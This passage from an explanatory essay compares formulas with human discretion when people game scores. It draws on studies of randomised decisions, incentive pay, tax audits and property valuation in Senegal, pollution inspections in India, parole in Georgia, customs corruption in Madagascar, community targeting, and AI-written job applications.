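Braverman and Garg suggest making the information noisier instead. If applicants can influence a record but can't control the random error in it, a small improvement is less likely to get them over the cutoff. A lender that never sees the exact score also isn't tempted to use it. In their examples, the right amount of noise can improve accuracy, remove a disadvantage for a minority group whose gaming costs differ from the majority's, or do both. A regulator could restrict what lenders see, which is easier to enforce than a promise to ignore the exact score. But the amount of noise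 has to suit the costs of gaming, because noise makes decisions worse if it doesn't deter anyone.

Another option is to randomise checks instead of decisions. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds audits to the usual model, in which only the scoring rule deters gaming. A lender or tax office could inspect some files more closely, chosen at random, without refusing anyone at random. Like any check, this works best against false entries. Heavier penalties can make up for fewer checks, but they also do more harm to honest people who are wrongly accused.

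### Hiding which measure will count

Unpredictability may also encourage people to do their job properly when a score covers several kinds of work. This idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examination would test. Bevan and Hood made a similar proposal in 2004 for English health services, which had gamed published performance targets.

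*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when it is worth making a pay formula unpredictable. Suppose a hospital manager has to reduce both waiting times and infections, and only the manager knows which is easier. If the manager knows the pay formula, he or she will concentrate on the easier task. The employer could instead write two formulas, one giving more weight to waiting times and the other to infections, and toss a coin between them after the work is done. A manager who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks, to avoid doing badly under either formula.

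People who dislike risk want higher pay to accept this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known formula is better if the employer already knows which task is easier for the manager, if the manager dislikes risk too little, or if the employer has little need for the manager to balance the tasks. Hiding the formula is better in several other cases, for example when the manager only slightly prefers one task, or when the manager strongly dislikes risk and the results are easy to measure accurately.

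The argument depends on attitudes to risk, as it did for uncertain fines. To someone who cares only about average pay, a coin toss between two formulas is equivalent to a known formula with the average of their weights. The lotteries over loans, by contrast, deter even people who are indifferent to risk.

The model offers some support for human discretion. Ederer and colleagues report that an employer can get similar benefits without committing to a coin toss if it waits to see the results before choosing a formula. An official who decides afterwards which parts of someone's record matter most has much the same power. But the manager must still be uncertain what the official will choose. If the official always rewards waiting times, the manager will learn this and neglect infections.

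### An inconsistent judge compared with a designed lottery

An inconsistent group of officials can produce the same odds as a designed lottery. Suppose a lender's officers each apply their own cutoff, the cutoffs are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and applicants don't know which officer they will get. An applicant's chance of acceptance then rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.4 to 100% at 0.8, as in the lottery that made errors on 10% of applicants. Such inconsistency can deter gaming, and in the right amount it can lead to better decisions than a fixed cutoff.

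But the officers' cutoffs would vary by the right amount only by luck. If they ranged only from 0.55 to 0.65, applicants in the low-cost group with true scores as low as 0.25 could still guarantee themselves a loan by gaming. If the cutoffs were spread over the whole scale from 0 to 1, nobody would game, but the lender would make the wrong decision for 26% of applicants, many of them clear cases. A lender that designs its own lottery can limit the randomness to borderline applicants and adjust how quickly the odds of a loan rise with the score. It still needs an estimate of manipulation costs to do this well, but it can correct the lottery if the estimate is poor, whereas few employers could adjust how much their officers disagree.

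Most employers also don't know how much their officials disagree. To find out, they need what Kahneman and colleagues call a noise audit, which can involve giving the same files to several officials and comparing their decisions. Employers who found large differences would probably try to reduce them, which would also shrink any deterrent effect.

Human inconsistency isn't purely random either. In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), an interview in The Regulatory Review, Sunstein mentions judges who are harsher because of a bad back, or more lenient because of a soft spot for certain claimants. He compares having the outcome depend on which judge hears the case to a lottery, and objects that it makes the law uncertain and unequal. A soft spot is worse than a lottery in that it favours the same kind of person every time. People who know about it can also take advantage of it, and an experienced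 lawyer may easily predict it when a first-time applicant can't.

A lender can make its random draw independent of race, sex and neighbourhood, though the score that sets the odds may still be biased. Kahneman and colleagues argue that an algorithm is much easier to test for discrimination than a person. An auditor can also check that the lender's computer drew at the published odds and that the lender kept to the result, which would help the lender resist the temptation to abandon the lottery. A loan officer faces the same temptation with every borderline applicant she believes to be good. If she accepts them all, applicants have as much reason to game the score as before.

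## Whether officials' wider knowledge beats a score

If inconsistent officials deter gaming only by luck, the best remaining argument for discretion is that officials know things the score leaves out. A loan officer can notice that an applicant's account of her job doesn't match her payslips, or that the shop she wants to expand has no customers. This is unlisted evidence, meaning information that a human judge can use but that isn't an input to the score. An applicant who has improved every input may still fail to convince an officer who considers this evidence.

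The earlier lending example shows how much officials' wider knowledge could help. Half of applicants can easily raise their scores, the other half can't, and the lender publishes a cutoff of 0.8. A quarter of all applicants then report a score of exactly 0.8, and 40% of that quarter are bad risks. If the lender accepts the whole cluster, it wrongly accepts 10% of all applicants. If an officer instead interviews everyone in the cluster and judges 80% of them correctly, the mistakes fall to 5% of all applicants. But accepting the whole cluster is right 60% of the time, so an officer who is right only 55% of the time makes things worse.

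The interview also makes gaming less attractive. A bad risk has to spend at least half the value of a loan to reach 0.8. That is worth it if 0.8 guarantees a loan, but not if she then has only a one-in-five chance of getting past the officer. If she expects the interview, she will leave her record alone.

The case for discretion assumes that evidence outside the formula is harder to fake than the facts the formula uses, but applicants can rehearse for interviews too. It also assumes that the lender can't add this evidence to the formula, yet some of it, such as a mismatch with payslips, is easy to add. That leaves the officer with evidence too rare or too varied to list in advance. The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg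 should overrule it. Meehl thought that formulas usually predicted better than clinicians, and warned that people with the power to overrule them would find such exceptions far too often.

### A boss's opinion as a check on a measure

Economists have studied the same idea in pay. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, begin with firms whose employees met the terms of their bonuses without doing what the firms intended. At the food company Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if profits rose from one year to the next, so they produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services. A boss who knows the business can see that such growth isn't real. The paper therefore considers pay that depends partly on subjective evaluation, meaning the boss's opinion of what the worker contributed.

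In their model, the employer can see the worker's contribution but can't prove it in court. A court can verify a measure such as reported profit, but only the worker knows how strongly that measure will respond to useful effort on a given day. Suppose that on half the days the measure rises twice as fast as the real contribution, and on the other half it doesn't respond at all. If pay depends only on the measure, the worker does nothing useful on the unresponsive days. With the best possible bonus, the firm gets 50% of what it could gain from ideal effort.

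The employer could instead halve that bonus and add a subjective one, half the size needed to produce ideal effort by itself. The worker would still make the ideal effort on responsive days and half of it on the others. The firm would get 87.5% of the possible gain, so adding judgment can recover much of the loss even if the firm keeps the measure.

The employer could do better still with a fully subjective bonus and no measure, but the worker has to trust the employer to pay it. The employer can call good work poor and keep the money, and no court will intervene. It will keep its promise only if losing workers' trust would cost it more in the long run than it saves by not paying. Baker and colleagues find that a good measure can weaken this incentive, because an employer that breaks its promise can fall back on the measure. But when the measure and the promise are each too weak to work alone,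 combining them may work.

Officials' use of evidence that the score leaves out protects against gaming only if they have a reason to use it honestly. Loan officers who earn commission on loan volume have no such reason, so a lender or public agency has to consider its officials' incentives too.

### Precise rules and anti-avoidance standards

Tax law has long combined fixed rules with human discretion. A precise rule lists the conditions that a transaction must meet. An anti-avoidance standard lets officials and courts disregard a transaction that meets every condition but has no real purpose except to save tax.

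The best-known American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, dissolved the new company within days and sold the shares. On paper, this met the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose. The statute had no requirement about how long a company had existed or whether it had ever done anything, but the judges could consider both facts.

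Congress wrote a version of this approach into the tax code in 2010, and Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. Such standards give people less reason to search for gaps, since a scheme that fits the wording can still fail. They also leave a business with an unusual but genuine transaction unsure how much tax it owes.

In both countries the precise rules still decide ordinary cases. The standard applies only when someone follows the rules in a way that defeats their purpose, and British tax officials must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using it. The law's experience is a reason to back up a formula with some judgment. It is little help in deciding whether officials should judge every case without a formula, which depends on how much they know.

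### Tax audits in Senegal

Senegal has tested its tax inspectors' knowledge in a large trial. Until 2017 the inspectors chose all the firms to audit, relying on experience and a few rules of thumb, such as leaving out small firms and those audited recently. Many of them specialise in one industry or district, so they may know things about a firm that its tax return doesn't show. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, registered the trial to find out whether this private information was valuable enough to justify the risk that inspectors would discriminate.

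In *How to target enforcement at scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) built the competing formula from each firm's tax returns, linked to customs records, government payments and reports from trading partners. A firm gained points for discrepancies, such as declaring less revenue than the other records implied, and for anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. Discrepancies counted for more, because a firm can have a low margin just from doing badly. The researchers chose the weights by judgment, since the authority had few digital records of past audits to estimate them from. They then ranked the firms in each tax office by their total points over four years.

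Inspectors chose half of the firms for full audits, which a team carries out at the firm's premises, and the other half were the firms with the highest risk scores. For desk audits, which a single inspector does from the office, inspectors' picks and high-scoring firms made up equal shares, and the researchers drew the rest at random. The same inspectors handled all the cases and knew which ones they or their managers had picked.

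*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that tax audits selected by a formula detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors, and that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's selections. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

Bachas and colleagues put the gap at 89% in the paper's 2025 Centre for Economic Policy Research version, and the World Bank's version once gave the same figure. The World Bank's record of the paper now gives 47%, as do the replication files (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*), so 47% is the current estimate. Two World Bank reviewers ran the code and reproduced every result in the main part of the paper (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*).

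That check shows that the numbers follow from the data and the code, but the estimate could still change with further analysis. An earlier abstract by Brockmeyer reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion, and that the formula's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. The inspectors' advantage now looks substantial, but its size has depended heavily on the version of the analysis.

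The 47% also doesn't purely measure who is better at finding evaders, because inspectors could work harder on the firms they had picked, and the trial left their pay and careers unchanged. They may have skipped the formula's cases because they knew from evidence the formula didn't include that those firms had little to hide, or because they disliked having a list imposed on them. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, differences in the recorded facts about the firms can't explain why inspectors skipped so many of the formula's cases, which fits either explanation. The IGC, which supports research on economic growth in poorer countries, sees carrying out the audits as the main bottleneck.

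Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a more sophisticated formula, built with machine learning, would have detected only moderately more evasion. They attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

### Property values in Dakar

In another Senegalese experiment, the formula did much better than officials. Property owners in Senegal owe an annual tax of 8.6% of the rent their property earns or could earn, with a reduction for owner-occupiers. The government has almost no reliable data on rents, so it used to send officials to look at buildings and estimate their value. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested this method against the formula during the first digital property census of Dakar, the capital.

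The census covered about 41,600 properties in 94 neighbourhoods. In a random half of the neighbourhoods, officials asked occupants about rents where they could and otherwise used their judgment. In the other half, they recorded 18 features visible from outside, such as the type of fence and whether there was a balcony. Software used these features, the location and the built area to predict each property's value, and the officials did not see the prediction. The researchers also calculated a simpler prediction from location and building size alone, with no input from the officials.

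Licensed property assessors independently valued a sample of buildings, which gave the researchers a benchmark for 2,289 properties. The next table compares the three methods. The tax rates are medians, and the spread is the average distance of a property's tax rate from the median, as a percentage of that median.

| Method | Average error | Tax rate, cheapest fifth | Tax rate, most expensive fifth | Spread of tax rates |
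|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | – | 3.8% | 1.7% | 143% |
| Formula with officials' inputs | 45% lower | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Formula without them | 56% lower | 5.4% | 6.6% | 46% |
| Rate the law implies | – | 4.4% | 8.6% | – |

Officials undervalued most properties, especially expensive ones. For the most expensive fifth, the typical estimate was 23% of market value, so the owners of those properties paid the lowest rate. Differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in errors when officials used their judgment, but only 9% when they just entered property features for the formula.

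As expected, the longer formula was more accurate when assessors recorded the features, but it was less accurate when officials did. Officials made mistakes, especially with the type of cladding on a building, which had six categories and took some expertise to identify. These mistakes reduced accuracy more than the extra information improved it. Officials in Colombia and loan officers in Europe changed entries on purpose, but in Dakar ordinary errors were enough to make a formula more accurate without its human inputs.

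Officials undervalued expensive buildings because they didn't know how much such buildings were worth. Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign of bribery, though the owners of these buildings had the most to gain from low valuations. They showed officials a photograph of an expensive property, told them the neighbourhood and asked for an estimate. Nobody could gain from a low answer, yet the average estimate was 31% of the true value. In the census, officials undervalued expensive properties about as badly when they had not met the owner as when they had. A fact sheet on property values in the city did not help.

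Officials did use unlisted evidence, but not always to estimate market value, which is what the government had asked for. When the researchers told them that a building's owner was retired, they valued the building in the same photograph 31% lower, even though retired people's properties in Dakar are not worth less. Many officials thought it unfair for retired people to pay the tax at all, and seem to have lowered their estimates for that reason.

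Their local knowledge helped most with cheap properties. In the bottom fifth, the officials' typical estimate was 83% of the market value, whereas both formulas typically overvalued these buildings by almost a quarter. Officials came closest when they met the owner or when tenants lived there, presumably because they could learn the actual rent. Even in this group, the formulas had smaller errors on average, so officials mainly protected people with little property from being overcharged. A government that wants that protection could use officials for the cheapest fifth and the simpler formula for the rest, although it would sometimes put properties in the wrong group.

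To test whether officials knew something the formula had missed, Knebelmann and colleagues also added the officials' own valuations as another input. The share of predictions within 30% of the market value rose from 58% to 63%. If officials had learned a great deal on their visits, the improvement should have been much larger.

One weakness of the study is that it used the assessors' valuations both to build the formulas and to judge them. The results held on properties that the researchers had not used to build the formulas. When they built the formulas from owners' and tenants' survey answers instead, the formulas still did better than the officials, but less clearly.

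### Why the two Senegalese results differ

The officials in the two studies had very different skills. The tax inspectors were career specialists who had audited firms before. The property officials were 268 temporary employees with four days of training, and those who rented their own homes typically paid rents near the bottom of the market. The experts in Dakar were the licensed assessors, whose daily fee was ten times what the officials earned. The formula was designed to reproduce the assessors' judgment. The Dakar study therefore shows that a formula based on expert judgment can beat novices, but it doesn't test whether the formula can beat the experts.

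Better data also gave the Dakar formula an advantage. The researchers fitted it to 4,916 expert valuations of a representative sample of properties, which let them estimate how much weight to give each fact. They had no comparable examples for the audit formula, because nobody knows how much tax a firm has evaded until someone audits it, and the authority's few usable records came from firms that inspectors had already thought suspicious. Knebelmann and colleagues, comparing the two studies, point out that the audit formula was closer to a checklist of international best practice.

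Valuing buildings suited a formula better than choosing firms to audit. A building's value depends mostly on its location and size, which are both visible by satellite. Firms try to hide evasion, and much of the audit formula's information came from their own returns. Even when a formula identifies a suspicious firm, inspectors still have to prove that it owes money. IGC describes a similar difficulty in an Indian state, where machine learning was good at spotting ghost firms but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The proxies it had learned from did not correspond closely to violations the authorities could act on.

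The two studies can't show how much each difference mattered, because the differences all point the same way. The modest gain that Bachas and colleagues expected from machine learning suggests that better weights alone would not have been enough. The formula probably also needed information about firms that nobody had recorded.

Officials can use a score together with their own knowledge. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors who handled reports of child maltreatment received a risk score alongside the usual case records and still made the decision. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 of these referrals. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Because the trial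 compared supervisors with and without the score, it shows that the score added to what they knew, but not whether they made better decisions than the score alone would have.

### Inspections in India and case lists in Peru

Officials may also know where to look for trouble when a regulator can't check everyone. Gujarat, India, had too few pollution inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so the inspectors chose which plants to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to add inspections whose targets it could not choose.

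In the experiment described in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a random 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants received extra inspections and the other 479 continued as before. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator did not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

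The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues found that the random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose. When free to choose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year and might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. In an earlier version of the study, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group imposed about half as much cost on a plant as one in the comparison group.

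The researchers then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect and how plants responded. In simulations with this model, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

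A random draw is a weak comparison, however, because it uses no information. The Indian result shows that the regulator knew something useful, but much of that knowledge may have been facts that a formula could also use, such as a plant's previous readings. The result also qualifies the case for random checks as a defence against gaming. Plants can't predict a random inspection, but an agency with few inspectors will send many of them to plants that are fairly clean.

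Managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency used knowledge of their staff as well as of the cases. In an experiment by Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), analysts received their lists of cases either from a manager or from an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower among analysts with the algorithm's lists. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the automated lists ended that matching. A score for the riskiness of a case would not contain what managers knew about their staff. But an algorithm could presumably take account of analysts' experience if its designers recorded it, along with some measure of each case's complexity.

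### Parole in Georgia

The US state of Georgia provides evidence on how people behave when an official judges them. Kuziemko (2013), in *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, studied what happened when the state limited its parole board's discretion. The board had been able to release prisoners well before the end of their sentences. It then adopted a policy that people convicted of certain serious offences from 1998 onwards must serve at least 90% of their sentences, whatever they did in prison.

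Kuziemko compared these prisoners with others the policy did not affect. Once they had little prospect of early release, prisoners broke more rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and were more likely to return to prison. The hope of persuading the board had apparently encouraged them to change.

A prisoner who takes a course just to impress the board is gaming. If prisoners had only been gaming, they would have taken fewer courses after the reform but reoffended at the same rate. Reoffending rose, so at least some of their earlier effort must have been real improvement, although boards can be too trusting. The evidence is strongest if nothing else changed for the affected prisoners at the same time, and some doubt remains because they had committed different offences from the comparison group.

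Kuziemko also found that the board could partly predict who would reoffend. In 1981 Georgia released a large group of prisoners on a single day to relieve overcrowding, including some whom the board had meant to keep much longer than others. Those with later planned release dates reoffended more. This comparison is normally impossible because the prisoners whom a board considers dangerous stay in prison and have no chance to reoffend.

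The alternative in Georgia was a fixed sentence, which gives no credit for anything a prisoner does. A score that counted completed programmes would have preserved some of the incentive, though prisoners might have chosen the easiest programmes that earned points. The board's own guidelines combined the severity of the crime with a points score for the prisoner's chance of success on parole, and members could depart from the recommendation. Kuziemko's results therefore support rewarding prisoners for becoming less dangerous, but they don't show that a board does this better than a well-designed score.

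### Accuracy before people have adapted

None of the four comparisons tests whether officials hold up better than a formula once people start gaming the system. The two Senegalese studies measure how accurate officials and formulas were when the formulas were new. The Indian study compares officials with a random draw, and the Georgian study shows how people respond to losing discretion when no score replaces it.

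In the Senegalese audit trial, the formula used returns from the previous four years, most of which firms had filed before it existed. Evaders had falsified their returns, but not to game this formula, so gaming can't explain why it did worse than officials. It would probably do even worse if firms came to understand it.

Firms can learn inspectors' habits too. A firm that realises inspectors tend to skip recently audited companies may feel safe for a year or two after an audit. The trial can't show whether firms would learn the formula faster than the inspectors' habits, or which knowledge would help them more.

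Property owners in Dakar had also had no time to study the formula, so part of its advantage over the officials could disappear once they do. But Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the simpler version uses only location and built area, which leaves taxpayers little to adjust. An owner can't move a building, and making it smaller costs far more than the tax. The version with 18 features is more vulnerable to manipulation, because some of the features are cheap to change and an official has to record them all.

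Officials' estimates could also become less accurate over time. Before the census, only about 15% of property owners in the study areas were on the tax register, and the officials who visited them collected no money. Bribery was not widespread under those conditions, but it might not stay rare once owners had received several years of bills and knew how much an official's estimate could save them.

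To compare how well the two methods resist gaming, a government would have to run both for several years in similar districts, let people find out how each works, and check a random sample of cases against the facts every year. The argument depends on how quickly each method's errors grow, because whichever starts out more accurate could lose its lead as people learn to game the formula or influence the officials.

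## How human judges are manipulated

Without a long trial of that kind, the best evidence on whether people are harder to game than formulas comes from studies of specific ways to influence a judge. People can lie to an official, lobby or bribe her, ask her to favour a friend, or give her documents that make them look better than they are. Charm and bribes don't work on a formula itself, although people can bribe whoever enters its data.

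### Lies in interviews and hearings

An interview protects a lender only if the officer can tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and believed 61% of truths, so they leaned towards trusting people.

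In the earlier lending example, 40% of the applicants clustered at 0.8 are bad risks. If every bad risk lies in the interview, every good borrower tells the truth, and the officer lends to the people she believes, she accepts 61% of the good borrowers and 53% of the bad risks. She judges 55% of the cluster correctly, compared with 60% if she lent to all of them. Good borrowers make up 63% of the people she lends to, compared with 60% of the cluster, so the interview hardly improves on the score. It may still deter some bad risks from gaming, but only by making a loan less certain for everyone, as a lottery would.

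Those figures come from tests in which strangers had only a person's words and manner to go on. A loan officer who also calls an applicant's employer will catch more lies, but a lender that uses a formula can make the same call. Experience alone doesn't seem to help much, since police officers and judges have generally done no better than students in such tests.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares 66 kinds of behaviour across 153 samples and finds that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Officers may therefore disbelieve an honest applicant who is nervous or muddled and believe a fluent liar. Applicants differ in how well they can game an interview, as they do with scores, and officers have no simple way to adjust for this.

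Manipulation may matter most in parole hearings. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, studied Canadian federal prisoners who applied for early release and found that those with psychopathy were 2.5 times more likely than the others to get it. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include superficial charm, habitual lying and a lack of remorse, and it is a well-known warning sign for reoffending. Spears (2010), in the newspaper article *'True predators' 2.5 times more likely to gain parole, study shows*, reports that the sample was 310 men, 90 of them psychopathic, who had served at least two years, mostly for violent crimes. Porter told the newspaper that such prisoners can manipulate even veteran officials, and he wanted special training for corrections staff.

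The comparison doesn't show what happened in the hearings, so Porter's explanation is an inference. The two groups may also have differed in their sentences or in the courses they had completed. Even so, a board that was good at picking out the safest prisoners should have produced the opposite difference. In Georgia, the parole board could partly predict who would reoffend. Both findings can be true, because a board may judge most prisoners sensibly and still fail with those who are best at deceiving it. Remorse, real or feigned, doesn't change the result of a formula that counts past offences.

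### Lobbying the person who decides

People can sway a decision without lying. An employee who wants a promotion may collect credentials, seek job offers elsewhere to show her worth, or spend time getting the right manager to notice her. Economists call such efforts influence activities. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that workers have good reason to engage in them because changing jobs is costly and contracts usually don't compensate workers for later decisions that go against them.

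Suppose two employees each value a promotion at $10,000, and the firm would gain $1,000 by promoting the better one. If the manager can choose freely, each employee may spend $2,000 worth of working time trying to win her over. The firm then loses $4,000 of work to gain $1,000, even if the manager chooses correctly. A rule that promotes whoever has served longest gives the employees nothing to lobby about. Milgrom concludes that an efficient organisation limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected but little to the organisation.

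Discretion gives people a reason to lobby officials, which is a drawback even when the officials make no mistakes. The effort spent on lobbying resembles the social burden of a gamed score. This objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. A bank has its own money at stake when it chooses borrowers, so an officer's judgment may be worth some lobbying. A welfare office dividing a fixed number of places among equally poor families gains much less from letting an official choose.

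When a formula replaces human judgment, people can still lobby whoever writes the formula, as Barr expects banks to do with the stress tests. But usually only large organisations find this worthwhile, since a single applicant gains little from a change that helps everyone like her.

### Bribery at Madagascar's main port

The strongest evidence of corrupted judgment comes from Toamasina, a port that collects 78% of Madagascar's non-oil customs revenue. Licensed brokers submit import declarations, and about 16 inspectors decide whether the declared goods and prices are believable. Customs software is supposed to assign declarations to inspectors at random, adjusting for workload, so that brokers can't arrange deals with them in advance. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the assignments followed this rule.

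Researchers looked for customs brokers whose declarations went to a particular inspector far more often than chance would allow. Such pairings accounted for 10% of all declarations. These declarations had higher risk scores in the customs service's own system, faced higher taxes and listed lower prices than usual for the same goods, so an honest inspector should have examined them more closely. Instead, inspectors were more lenient the further their dealings with a broker exceeded the expected share. A 10-point excess was associated with a 20% cut in clearance time, or about four hours, and a 2.8-percentage-point drop in the chance that the inspector recorded fraud, which averaged only 8%.

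Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme, the port would have collected 26% more tax on these declarations and 3% more overall. Two inspectors typically accounted for 55% of the losses in any half-year. They still collected more tax per declaration than their honest colleagues, because the scheme sent them the most valuable cargoes, which brought in a lot of money even after a large discount. A manager who ranked inspectors by revenue would therefore have rewarded them.

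The researchers never observed a bribe. They tested whether inspectors were simply quicker with brokers they knew, overworked, or tired outside office hours, and none of these explained the pattern. Better evidence came from a reform in which an outside company took over the random assignment, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. Within months, customs IT staff had found a way to withhold some declarations from the company, 7.2% of the total. These went disproportionately to the inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before.

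Good pay had not prevented any of this. Inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per person, and received 5% to 20% of the fines they issued. But only 6% of inspectors in a national survey thought the service punished unethical conduct, and a broker with a valuable cargo could presumably offer more than the bonus.

The risk score in this case flagged the right declarations, but the officials who had the power to act on it let them through. Giving officials more information doesn't fully solve the problem. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped inspectors curb fraud, but that corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

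However, brokers got the inspectors they wanted mainly because IT staff tampered with the software. A corrupt IT department could tamper with a risk score too, so the case does not clearly favor automation.

### Neighbours as judges

Some governments ask local people to decide who is poor. Neighbours may know that a family with a solid house has just lost its main earner, which a formula based on possessions will miss. But neighbours may also want to help their relatives and friends.

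*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of choosing households for a cash payment in 640 Indonesian communities, which averaged 54 households each. In a random third of the communities, the government used a formula. In another third, residents met and ranked all the households from richest to poorest. In the rest, residents made a ranking first, and the government then applied the formula to the households near the bottom.

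The formula misclassified 30% of households, judged by what they spent. The error rate was about three percentage points higher for both methods that involved residents, a difference that would hardly affect poverty in a typical programme. Residents were much happier with the lists they had made, and complained 60% less.

The experiment also tested whether local leaders steered money to their families. In half of the communities that held meetings, the organisers invited only leaders, such as teachers, religious leaders and neighbourhood heads. Favouritism should have made the lists from these meetings less accurate, but the error rates were the same. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money when residents chose than when the formula did, whatever their income.

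Residents' rankings contained information about spending that the formula lacked. Most of their apparent errors came from defining poverty differently. For example, they ranked widows as poorer than the widows' spending implied, much as officials in Dakar undervalued retired people's homes. Residents also got tired, and their rankings went from more accurate than the formula at the start of a meeting to less accurate by the end.

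But the payment was about $3, a little more than a day's wage, and households received it only once. Few people will risk their reputation for that, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen with larger sums.

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank their peers by how much each business would grow with extra money. They then gave $100 grants to a random third of the 1,345 owners in the study. The rankings predicted returns well. The average owner earned a return of 9.4% a month on the extra capital, but those ranked in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. According to VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, handing out the grants by these rankings would have more than tripled the growth that the random grants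 produced.

The researchers told half of the owners that their rankings would influence who got a grant, and these owners skewed their rankings to favour family and friends. So people could be well informed and still give less reliable answers when money was at stake. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main findings, though they found one minor coding error.

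*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* reports that two simple changes reduced the bias. Owners were more truthful when others could hear their rankings, and when they earned a small payment for agreeing with the rest of the community's reports. Publicity may also help explain why Alatas and colleagues found no capture, since residents in that study ranked one another in open meetings. But the payments reward people for repeating a common opinion even when it is wrong, and they would fail if everyone agreed in advance what to say.

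Judges of this kind are reliable only to the extent that they have reason to tell the truth. A lender that phones an applicant's employer or landlord for a reference also depends on informants, and most lenders don't publish the answers or pay for accurate ones.

### Letters that anyone can write

Human judges often rely on documents that take effort to produce, but AI has made many of these nearly effortless. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small tasks and workers reply with a price and a short letter. The data run from January 2021 to July 2024, spanning the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

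A language model scored how closely each letter fitted the job, from 0 to 18. Before ChatGPT, a good score took a little effort. Workers spent only a minute and a half on average reading the advertisement and writing their reply, but those who spent longer wrote better-fitting letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The letter was therefore a useful sign of a worker's quality, although the text itself contained little evidence of skill.

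In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI writing tool. Letters written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among workers who used the tool, those who spent more time on a letter got lower scores.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a clearly better letter | $26 | $15 |
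| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | none |

In the table, a "clearly better" letter is one standard deviation above another. A typical bid was about $140. The last figure is based on only 1,659 completed hires, so a weak link may remain. If there is none, employers were still paying for better letters even though they were no longer informative.

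Supporters of discretion can point out that employers adapted without a central office having to revise a rule. Before ChatGPT, a letter three points better raised a worker's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared, and was about 10% once the site had its own tool. But employers could only stop trusting the letters. They had little to replace the information the letters used to carry, since facts such as a worker's reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

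Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market to estimate what happens when letters become worthless. In their simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lose almost nothing because wages fall too, but skilled workers lose out because they can no longer show that they are skilled. The simulation removes letters from the earlier market completely, whereas employers on the real site still gave them some weight.

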